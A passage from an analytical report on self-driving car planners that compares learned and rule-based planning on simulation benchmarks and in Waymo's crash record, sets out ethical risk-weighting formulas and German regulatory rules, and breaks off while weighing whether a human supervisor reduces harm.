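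*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) gives a more thorough answer, which is never to give up a safe fallback. The car follows a new plan only if, one step later, it will still have a fallback that is safe whatever other road users do. If no such plan exists, it carries out the fallback it found in the previous step. A car that starts with a safe fallback will therefore always have one. The car would pull out to pass the cyclist only if it could safely abandon the manoeuvre at any moment.

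This is close to a real guarantee, but it assumes that the software never underestimates where others could go. The method considers only movements that traffic rules allow, so the guarantee may not cover an oncoming driver who breaks the speed limit, even though such drivers are among those the car most needs protection from.

### Brittle checks

Wayve's objection, that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in unpredictable situations, applies to a scripted check as much as to a scripted planner. If a lorry has shed its load and a police officer is waving traffic through a red light on the wrong side of the road, a learned planner might propose the right path and have it rejected by a check based on traffic law. Tesla had a related reason for abandoning its older, explicit code. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more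 similar than people think* that "codifying human values was really difficult".

Waymo replied in Claims Journal that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". That is an assertion, but a better argument supports it. A separate check only has to detect when a path is about to hit something, because hitting something is nearly always a bad idea, even at the scene of an accident. It doesn't have to codify human values or determine how to respond to the lorry. This works well for physical limits but less well for traffic law, where exceptions are part of ordinary driving. According to Claims Journal, Wayve's system also identifies safe paths, but it uses AI to produce a "safety map" of the traffic and find paths through it.

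Waymo's approach to this has become somewhat more like Wayve's. Waymo calls its validation layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, alongside the hard physical constraints. Such a layer might learn to let the car follow the police officer's signals. But as the check depends more on learning, it becomes less like a short list of limits that a regulator could read, and it increasingly needs the same kind of testing as the planner.

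## Whether learned systems do less harm

Researchers can compare planners in simulation, using the same streets and traffic for each, or count crashes on real roads. Only the road counts include real injuries. But those counts reflect the whole service, including its sensors and choice of streets, whereas in simulation researchers can change only the planner.

### Ordinary streets and crashed cars

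Much of the research uses nuPlan, a simulator built on recordings of real driving. Its standard test, Val14, has 1,118 scenes of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian. In the version with reactive traffic, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a written formula that keeps them a safe distance from the car in front. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* explains that pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does.

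The car scores between 0 and 100 points in each scene. A serious violation can reduce the score to zero. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, comfort, speed and how close the car came to a collision. A second test, interPlan, uses 80 harder scenes made by modifying nuPlan scenes. It has ten scenes of each of eight kinds, including crashed cars in the road, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians.

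Le Large and colleagues give these scores for both tests:

| Planner | How it decides | nuPlan, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | Recorded path | 80.32 | 14.76 |
| Predictive Driver Model (PDM-Closed) | Written rules | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive | Learned from recordings | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive with extra processing | Learned, then refined by hand-written steps | 92.96 | 44.05 |
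| GIGAFLOW | Learned by self-play | 93.8 | No score |
| Mosaic | Written and learned, with a check | 94.18 | 54.10 |

The replayed human driving scores only 80.32, but the replayed car keeps going even if a simulated car brakes where the real one did not. The score therefore does not show that the planners drive better than people. When the movements of all other road users are also replayed, the same human driving scores 93.53. On interPlan it scores 14.76, because the human driver never met the obstacles that researchers added later.

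The Predictive Driver Model's score also deserves less weight, because its designers aimed to do as well as possible on nuPlan and it chooses its path with a formula very close to nuPlan's scoring formula. GIGAFLOW's 93.8 is more impressive, since its training included no nuPlan data.

Still, neither score is a good measure of harm. The Predictive Driver Model and the processed version of FlowDrive had the same number of at-fault collisions, although their scores differ by nearly a point. In the Mosaic researchers' own run of the Predictive Driver Model, 35 scenes scored zero, accounting for about 3 of the 8 points it lost. It lost the other 5 through lesser faults, such as slow progress. GIGAFLOW's lead of 1.7 points could therefore come from fewer crashes or only from faster driving.

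The interPlan results count against the expectation, held by advocates of learning, that it helps most in unfamiliar situations. FlowDrive scores below the Predictive Driver Model on interPlan, and the largest gains have come from better rules. Ghosh and colleagues report 72 for their rule-based planner, 40 for their learned one and 74 for the two combined, well above Mosaic's 54.10. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* reports that the Predictive Driver Model's interPlan score rose to 63.66 when it could consider other lanes and had 60 candidate paths instead of 15. Its score on nuPlan, the standard test, fell slightly from 92.28 to 91.60, so that test alone would not have shown the benefit.

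A cleaner comparison in the same paper kept the Predictive Driver Model's scoring formula and changed only the source of the 15 candidate paths. With hand-written candidates, the planner scored 92.28 on nuPlan, which tests ordinary driving, and 41.88 on interPlan, which tests unfamiliar situations. The learned source that did best on nuPlan, a network called DiffusionPlanner, scored 91.13 there but only 25.76 on interPlan.

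But all the learned planners in that experiment were trained by imitation. GIGAFLOW learned by trial and error and has no interPlan score, so the results count against copying human drivers more than against learning in general. The overall averages also hide large differences between types of scene. With Mosaic's check in place, the processed FlowDrive scored 78 in scenes with jaywalking pedestrians, against 54 for the Predictive Driver Model, but 39 against 62 in dense traffic. There were only ten scenes of each type, so one bad result can move an average by up to ten points, but it would matter for pedestrian safety to find out whether the first difference is real.

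### Telling the planner what the sign means

Traffic signs are a more direct test of whether learned planners can follow written rules. Smirnova and colleagues tested several planners without giving them access to the rules, and every one succeeded in fewer than one test in ten. A rule-based car-following model did best, and a planner trained by reinforcement learning did worst.

The researchers then gave each planner explicit constraints for the signs, such as braking hard before a stop line. Success rates rose to between 64% and 80%, and the planner that had ranked last now ranked first. The learned planner they retrained on compliant drives did almost as well, at 72.3%. It obeyed the sign in 96.6% of tests, and most of its remaining failures came from getting stuck, crashing or leaving the road before it arrived. In a subset of the tests, hiding the meaning of the signs from it reduced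 its success rate from 72.8% to 15.4%.

The retraining also reduced collisions, from 43.3% of tests to 12.0%. Across the nine planners without built-in constraints, those that obeyed more signs tended to crash less, with a rank correlation of −0.93. This makes sense because many signs exist to keep road users out of each other's way. In these tests, having the rule at all mattered far more than whether it was supplied as code or as training examples. However, the simulator gave the planners the exact identity of each sign, whereas a real car can misread a sign behind a branch.

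### 271 million miles without a driver

The best road evidence comes from Waymo, whose planner is largely learned and has a separate check. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its public comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
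|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

People outside cars benefit too. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. The largest drop is in crashes between vehicles at junctions, from 404 expected injury crashes to 15. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88, and a driverless car can do little to stop an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

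Chance can't explain differences this large. The figures work out to about 3 crashes with a death or serious injury, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The same calculation for all injuries gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. Waymo cannot classify a crash as serious until it has the police report, so a few late reports could raise the count of serious crashes, but it would take dozens to reach the benchmark.

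Waymo's researchers have also published peer-reviewed versions of this work. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, reports that the first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. A later paper, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at junctions, as in the current figures. The reduction has stayed roughly constant since the first paper, while the mileage has grown nearly forty-fold.

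### Choosing the human driver

The main uncertainty is in the human benchmark. Waymo uses police-recorded crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same cities, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

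Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, and crashes in which its car was legally parked. This is a reasonable way to match the police data on human-driven cars, which exclude the same crashes. But if a Waymo car stopped suddenly and caused two cars behind it to collide with each other, the crash would not appear in the comparison.

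The percentage reduction in injuries in each city depends mostly on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco.

An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, gives a somewhat less favourable picture. Its researchers read 736 reports of crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 involving automated vehicles from several companies. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police. On that basis, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and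 81% fewer with injuries, over about 50 million miles.

The IIHS injury figure almost matches Waymo's. But in San Francisco, where Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injuries, its largest among the bigger cities, IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they count different outcomes over different years, but quoting only the 90% for San Francisco omits the much smaller reduction in reportable crashes.

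Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% against recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the difference is not just a result of comparing new cars with old ones. The evidence is not fully independent, because Waymo's research includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re (Quartz, 2026).

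The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the IIHS figures don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. That comparison matters less to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis than to a careful driver deciding whether to take one, because drunk and distracted drivers are among those the robotaxis would replace in the city.

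Jacobs also reports that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets cause fewer serious injuries whoever is driving, so part of the difference in harm may come from where the cars go. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark, which is surprising for cars with lidar and radar, unless the taxis do more of their driving at night.

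Crash statistics omit some harm. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, but blocking a junction does not count as a crash. An article on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026) describes a Waymo car that held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. If a patient died because of such a delay, the death would not appear in any of the tables above.

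### Why Tesla's crashes are hard to count

Tesla relies heavily on a single learned network, so its record would be especially useful for judging whether learned systems do less harm. Most crash reports that NHTSA receives about supervised systems concern Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of the fleet than to greater risk per mile. A carmaker with a million cars on the road will report more crashes than one with a thousand, even if its system is safer.

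Dividing the crashes by the miles driven would help, but the resulting rate would still measure the driver and the software together. When a driver grabs the wheel and avoids a cyclist, the software's mistake does not appear in the crash data. NHTSA's order covers any crash in which the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, so the data can also include crashes caused by a driver's own mistake after she takes over. A low crash rate for supervised Teslas would show that the combination works well on the roads where people choose to switch the system on, but not how the software would perform without supervision.

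Tesla's driverless taxis avoid this problem, and their safety could be assessed quickly. The benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A service that drove about 800,000 miles without an injury crash could claim with 95% confidence to have a lower rate than human drivers, if the benchmark suited its streets. But companies don't have to disclose their driverless mileage. ConsumerAffairs notes that IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

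### How many miles without a death

Deaths take much longer to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in 2016 how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in m miles is

P = e^(−rm)

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the figures that Kalra and Paddock used, so r is 0.0000000109. To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer, m has to be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would get through without a death only 5% of the time. Setting P to 0.05 gives

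m = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but not without a death. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Each death raises the mileage required:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
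|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would lead to about three deaths on average. If the motorcyclist's death was the only one, that is encouraging but weak evidence that the fleet is safer, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had one death or none about 20% of the time.

Even this calculation compares two different quantities. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Counting the motorcyclist's death entirely against Waymo is therefore too harsh, especially as its car was hit from behind. But the national figure also includes deaths on rural roads and freeways, where cars travel much faster than on most city streets. A fair benchmark for deaths would need to correct for both differences.

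Injury crashes are more common than fatal ones, so they provide firmer evidence, and a fleet that causes 95% fewer serious injuries would probably cause fewer deaths too. That inference could fail if driverless cars had rare, catastrophic crashes that human drivers don't have. A faulty software update could reach every car on the same night. Nothing in Waymo's record suggests such crashes, but a record of ordinary crashes is a poor guide to that risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also pointed out that, strictly, whenever the software changes, the evidence of its safety has to be collected again from the start. No company could work that way, so in practice people have to assume that the next version will be at least roughly as safe as the last.

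### A child in Santa Monica

Companies can also estimate what a human driver would have done in a particular crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. By Waymo's account, the child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

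If that is right, the difference matters, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.2. The imaginary human therefore starts braking 2 metres later than the Waymo car, which at 17 mph is only about a quarter of a second. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner than a person.

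The weaker assumption is that the human would have been driving at 17 mph. It was drop-off time at a school, and the SUV blocked the view. A driver who had slowed to 10 mph would have needed about 1.2 metres to brake to a stop. If the child had run out at the same distance, she would have stopped at least half a metre short of the child, even if she had reacted a quarter of a second later than the Waymo car. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school, which concerns how it was driving in the seconds before the child appeared.

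Many human drivers would have been going at 17 mph or faster, and some would have been looking at the school gate. Waymo's comparison assumes that a human driver would have approached in the same way, and tests only the emergency response, where a computer has its clearest advantage. To judge the approach, outsiders would need to know the car's speed over the last few hundred metres, what its sensors could detect, and how fast people normally drive past that school in the morning. Crash rates do reflect the approach, because a fleet that approaches schools too fast will eventually hit more children, but they can't show what would have happened to this child.

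### Same car, different planner

The road data are strong evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where it operates. They don't show that learned decisions do less harm than written ones. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, are never driven drunk, and stay in areas the company has mapped. A separate layer also checks their paths. A rule-based planner with the same advantages might also crash far less often than human drivers, and might crash less often than the learned one.

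The obvious experiment is to put two planners in identical cars, with the same sensors and the same safety check, and choose at random which one drives each day. Aviation has come closest, by running TCAS and ACAS X on the same simulated encounters. On the road, the main difficulty is again the number of miles needed. Suppose one planner has Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other has half that. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, each planner would have to drive about 70 million miles. If the second planner's rate were only 20% lower, each would have to drive more than 500 million.

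Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting more common events than injuries, such as near misses. If near misses were a hundred times as frequent, they would need 700,000 miles of driving instead of 70 million. But they would first have to show that near misses predict injuries equally well for both planners. A planner that brakes hard in uncertain situations could have many apparent near misses and very few crashes.

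Companies that have replaced a rule-based planner with a learned one already hold some data useful for comparing the two. Motional, for example, could run its old and new planners through the same recorded situations in closed-loop simulation and publish the results. Crash counts and miles driven for each software version would also help, as long as the cars kept driving on the same kinds of street.

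Waymo could publish how often its validation layer rejects a path, and what would probably have happened if the car had followed it. If the layer rejected one dangerous path every 10,000 miles, it would have rejected about 27,000 over 271.3 million miles. At the human benchmark rate, 58 crashes with serious injuries would be expected over that distance. Much of Waymo's safety record would then be due to the validation layer.

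## Whether minimal harm can be specified

Crash statistics count injuries after they happen, but a planner that minimises harm needs a numerical estimate of harm beforehand. Somebody must therefore decide whose harm counts, how to grade an injury, how much weight to give an unlikely crash and how much delay to accept to avoid one. The designers of ACAS X faced a simpler version of this problem when they decided how heavily to penalise an alert. It is harder on a street, where a car can often make one person safer only by putting another in more danger.

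Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that turns these decisions into formulas. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate many possible paths, and estimate the risk that each one creates for every road user.
2. Sort the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid.
3. Calculate a cost for each path in the best level that contains any.
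4. Follow the cheapest path for one time step, then start again.

The planner calculates risk as in the cyclist example. The probability of a collision comes from a neural network that forecasts where other road users will be, with a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the most likely position. The risk to a cyclist changes along the path, and the planner keeps only the highest value. The researchers chose this because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments are not independent. As a result, the planner assigns the same risk to a path that exposes the cyclist to that highest value for five seconds as to one that exposes him to it for half a second.

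### Grading an injury

Harm runs from 0 to 1. For road user A in a crash with road user B, the planner calculates

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

- m_A and m_B are the masses of the two road users, v_A and v_B their speeds, and α the angle between their directions of travel.
- Δv is the sudden change in A's velocity.
- c₀, c₁ and c_area are values that the researchers fitted to US crash records. The last depends on the area of impact.
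- H is the harm to A.

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres a second hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 5 metres a second and weighs 90 kilograms with his bicycle. The collision changes his velocity by 4.7 metres a second and the car's by only 0.3. If the car instead hits an identical car head-on, with both travelling at 10 metres a second, each car's velocity changes by 10 metres a second. The researchers fitted the second formula separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, because the same change in velocity does more harm to people who have no vehicle body to protect them.

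H is the estimated probability of an injury of at least level 3, "serious", on a six-level medical scale. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. The planner therefore assigns the same harm to a crash that would certainly break a pedestrian's thigh and one that would certainly kill her. It also leaves out property damage, age, gender and quality of life. Most people would accept those exclusions more readily than the equal treatment of death and serious injury, but each is a moral decision that changes how the planner ranks some paths. The harm formula is still far more detailed than GIGAFLOW's collision penalty.

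### Why the risk can't be zero

A normal distribution never falls to zero, so the forecast gives the cyclist at least a tiny chance of being anywhere nearby, and every path past him carries some risk. A planner that minimised only risk would often keep the car stationary, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Even standing still isn't perfectly safe, because another driver can run into a stopped car.

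Somebody therefore has to put a price on delay. When valid paths exist, Geisslinger and colleagues add up three costs:

J_total = J_risk + J_comfort + J_mobility

J_comfort covers harsh acceleration and J_mobility covers slow progress. The paper also sets a ceiling, the maximum acceptable risk. The planner may choose a path above this ceiling only if no valid path lies below it, and the planner then ignores comfort and progress. In one illustration, the car stays behind a group of cyclists because overtaking would exceed the ceiling, however much time it would save.

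The paper doesn't give a value for the ceiling. It suggests the safety of human drivers as a first indication, but predicts that the public will demand much more from a machine. If a car took one risk per mile, each exactly at the ceiling, the ceiling would have to be about 1 in 5 million to match the human benchmark for serious crashes in Waymo's cities. A few thousand test scenarios are too few to check such a small probability, and the far end of a bell curve is a poor guide to how often cyclists fall off.

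### Two paths past a cyclist

The risk cost has four terms, which Geisslinger and colleagues combine as

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all road users. On a given street, ranking paths by the average is the same as ranking them by total risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users, which measures inequality.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ (gamma) of at least 1.
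- J_R is a discount on the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.
- w_B, w_E and w_M are weights.

Suppose the car can pass close to the cyclist (path A) or farther away (path B). The risks below are invented and are given in units of 1 in 10,000.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Average | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 1 | 13 | 4.33 | 6 |
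| B | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 2 |

Total risk alone favours A. If equality also counts, with weight w_B on total risk and w_E on equality, A scores 4.33w_B + 6w_E and B scores 5w_B + 2w_E, where lower is better. B is therefore preferable when w_E is more than one sixth of w_B. The facts of the situation don't determine whether w_E should be above or below that threshold. A defender of A can say that it injures fewer people. The cyclist can reply that A exposes him to five times the passenger's risk, and that the passenger is the one who wanted to get past.

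Including equality can also lead a planner to prefer a path that helps nobody. Imagine a path C on which all three people have a risk of 10. Compared with A, it makes the passenger and the oncoming driver much worse off and does nothing for the cyclist. But the average difference is now zero, so with equal weights on the two terms, the total is 10 for C and 10.33 for A. A planner minimising only this total would choose C over A. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. A lower weight on equality would avoid the result here, and so would a rule that discards any path that is worse for somebody and better for nobody.

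The term for the worst-off raises a different problem because it ignores probability. If the worst possible crash has a harm of 0.5 and γ is 1, the term is 0.5, over a thousand times the average risk on path A. Small differences between very unlikely crashes would then almost entirely determine the choice of path. If γ is 10, the term falls to about 0.001, roughly twice the average risk. The value of γ therefore determines how far an unlikely disaster can outweigh a milder but more likely crash.

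Responsibility changes the balance again. Suppose the cyclist has broken a traffic rule and the planner halves the weight of his risk. His 10 on path A now counts as 5 and his 6 on path B as 3, so A's lead in total risk doubles from 2 to 4. The weight on equality must now exceed one third of the weight on total risk before B wins. (This calculation divides the discount by the number of road users. The preprint's formula omits that step, but without it the planner could count a responsible person's risk as a benefit, which the researchers say they want to avoid.)

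To assign responsibility, the planner works out where each road user could legally go, and a possible collision outside that area counts against the person who left it. Drivers of heavy vehicles bear a little responsibility for their vehicles' mass alone. Assigning responsibility this way is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. But the researchers admit that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. It also ignores age, so it would make no allowance for a child who runs into the road.

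### Lower estimated risk, similar harm

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a standard planner that ignored risk and a "selfish" planner that considered only the risk to its own car. They gave equal weight to all the ethical terms except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

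Among the 100 highest risks for each group, both risk-aware planners produced lower risks than the standard planner for every group. The ethical planner left its own car with about the same risk as the selfish planner did, and considerably reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a crash hurts them more.

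These figures are the planner's own estimates of the quantity it minimises. When the researchers added up the harm in the simulated crashes, the total for people outside the car was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. If the risk model is the main cause, better weights won't help much, because the planner will be distributing a quantity that doesn't correspond closely to injuries. Other researchers can look into this, since the planner's public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, includes the settings for all three versions. A full run takes about 48 hours.

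### The view from the other car

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates everybody's risk from what its own car knows. They give the example of an automated car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The automated car has measured the gap and considers the manoeuvre safe, but the other driver may be badly frightened. Their own planner can minimise any of three costs:

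- the egoistic cost, which is the risk to the automated car as it estimates that risk itself;
- the altruistic cost, which is the risk to other road users, given how well they can predict what the automated car will do;
- the collective cost, which is the average of the other two.

If the figures for paths A and B stand for these estimates, the egoistic cost favours A (2 against 6) and the altruistic cost favours B (9 against 11). The collective cost favours A, because averaging the two costs gives the same ranking as total risk. The collective cost has no term for equality, so the ranking is unaffected by the cyclist bearing most of the risk on A.

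Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic cost produced the worst overall result because it exposed the car to much more risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective cost did.

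Considering other people's views didn't always make the car more cautious. In one merging scene, it sped up and took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't.

But the researchers chose by hand how uncertain the other drivers were, because models that could estimate this are at an early stage. The simulated drivers also kept to recorded or scripted paths whatever the car did, even though a car in a blind spot is dangerous mainly because the other driver may change lanes without seeing it. The percentages therefore describe estimated risk, and the study doesn't show how many injuries the collective cost would prevent.

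### Who should choose the weights

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the Munich planner for taking some ethical principles out of context and combining principles that can directly oppose each other. Total risk and equality do oppose each other on paths A and B. This doesn't defeat the approach, since weights exist to settle such conflicts, but it means that most of the ethical judgement lies in choosing the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example and think that all road users should agree on the real ones.

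Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the federal transport minister appointed, had already tried to set limits on that choice in its 20 published rules. Traffic Technology Today puts the commission's membership at 14. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and the members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen.

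The rules require cars to protect people ahead of animals and property. Even this rule caused difficulty, because damage to property could also hurt people, for example through an oil spill from a tanker or a power cut across a city. The commission kept the rule because it was technically feasible and would probably prevent the most harm in most cases. Another rule prohibits any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable.

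The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should matter. In its rules, it forbids offsetting one victim against another but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission explains that the people on the airliner are identifiable, whereas programmers don't know in advance who the victims will be.

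The commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. It therefore requires the programming to reduce the risk to every road user equally. A planner that always minimised total risk might not meet this requirement. People who both drive and cycle could gain from cars that choose path A, but people who only cycle would face the higher risk every time. The members did not fully agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger.

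Some of this went into the bill for Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The bill requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the car can't avoid damaging one protected interest or another, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. A manufacturer could program either path A or path B under this clause, which sets no weight for equality or delay.

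An expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treats dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management and recommends giving cyclists and pedestrians protection similar to that of other road users. This favours path B, on which the cyclist and the passenger face the same risk, but it doesn't specify how much extra total risk would be too much to accept for that equality.

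*The Moral Machine experiment*, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, used a website that showed visitors pairs of unavoidable crashes and asked them to choose who should die. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Participants generally preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the German rules forbid favouring the young. The participants were volunteers who had come across the website, so they weren't a representative sample. The outcome of every choice was also certain, so a decision to save five people rather than one doesn't show how someone would compare risks of 10 and 6 in 10,000.

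Leaving the weights to buyers would probably favour passengers. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research showing that people have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others, which gives manufacturers a reason to build planners that put passengers first. They still want to give users some choice over the settings. That seems hard to reconcile with their call for agreement among all road users, since a cyclist cannot change the settings of the car behind him.

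### Dilemmas are rare, but margins are not

A common objection to this discussion is that real cars almost never have to choose a victim. A car that detects hazards well and slows down early will avoid most such situations, and the German commission wanted designers to prevent them. When one does arise, the car may have too little information about the people involved to do anything more sophisticated than brake.

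That is a good reason not to design a planner around the Moral Machine's crashes. But a planner still needs weights, because ordinary decisions about braking and distance also determine who is exposed to more risk, as IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* points out. IEAI is the Munich institute for AI ethics where Poszler works.

Suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists 50 million times a year, and an engineer moves its usual path 20 centimetres closer to them. If the change raises the cyclist's risk of serious injury by 1 in 10 million each time and lowers the oncoming driver's by 1 in 20 million, about five more cyclists and two or three fewer drivers will be seriously injured each year. This can happen without any car facing a dilemma, and an observer would see nothing wrong with any single manoeuvre.

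Planners without an explicit risk term also distribute risk. A written rule does so by setting a minimum distance to cyclists, and a planner trained by imitation does so by copying the distances in its recordings. A city could find out how a fleet treats cyclists without seeing its weights, by measuring how much room the cars leave on each side when they overtake.

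## Whether minimising harm means removing the human operator

Whatever weights a planner uses, a person may be able to overrule it, and that person can make mistakes too. This suggests an argument for full autonomy:

1. A vehicle should operate in whichever way causes the least expected harm.
2. The machine driving alone causes less harm than a human driving alone.
3. A human who can intervene causes more harm by intervening wrongly than he prevents by intervening well.
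4. So the human should go.

Premise 2 rules out a human operating alone, and premise 3 rules out a human and machine operating together. Premise 3, which people often leave out, is needed because a machine that drives better than people may still benefit from someone who catches a few of its mistakes.

Waymo's crash record supports premise 2 on the streets where the company operates. But the cars can request advice from staff in uncertain situations, so the record can't show how they would perform without it.

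### When a supervisor helps

Premise 3 depends on how good the machine is. A supervisor reduces the number of harmful outcomes when

e × c × r > (1 − e) × o × h

- e is the share of hazards in which the machine makes a harmful error.
- c is the share of those errors that the human catches.
- r is the share of caught errors that he repairs in time.
- o is the share of the machine's correct decisions that he overrides.
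- h is the share of those overrides that do harm.

Suppose the human catches half of the errors and repairs 80% of those. He also overrides 2% of correct decisions, and a tenth of those overrides do harm. These numbers are invented. For every 10,000 hazards, they give the following results:

| Machine's error rate | Harmful outcomes without supervisor | Errors repaired | Harmful overrides | Harmful outcomes with supervisor |
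|---|---|---|---|---|
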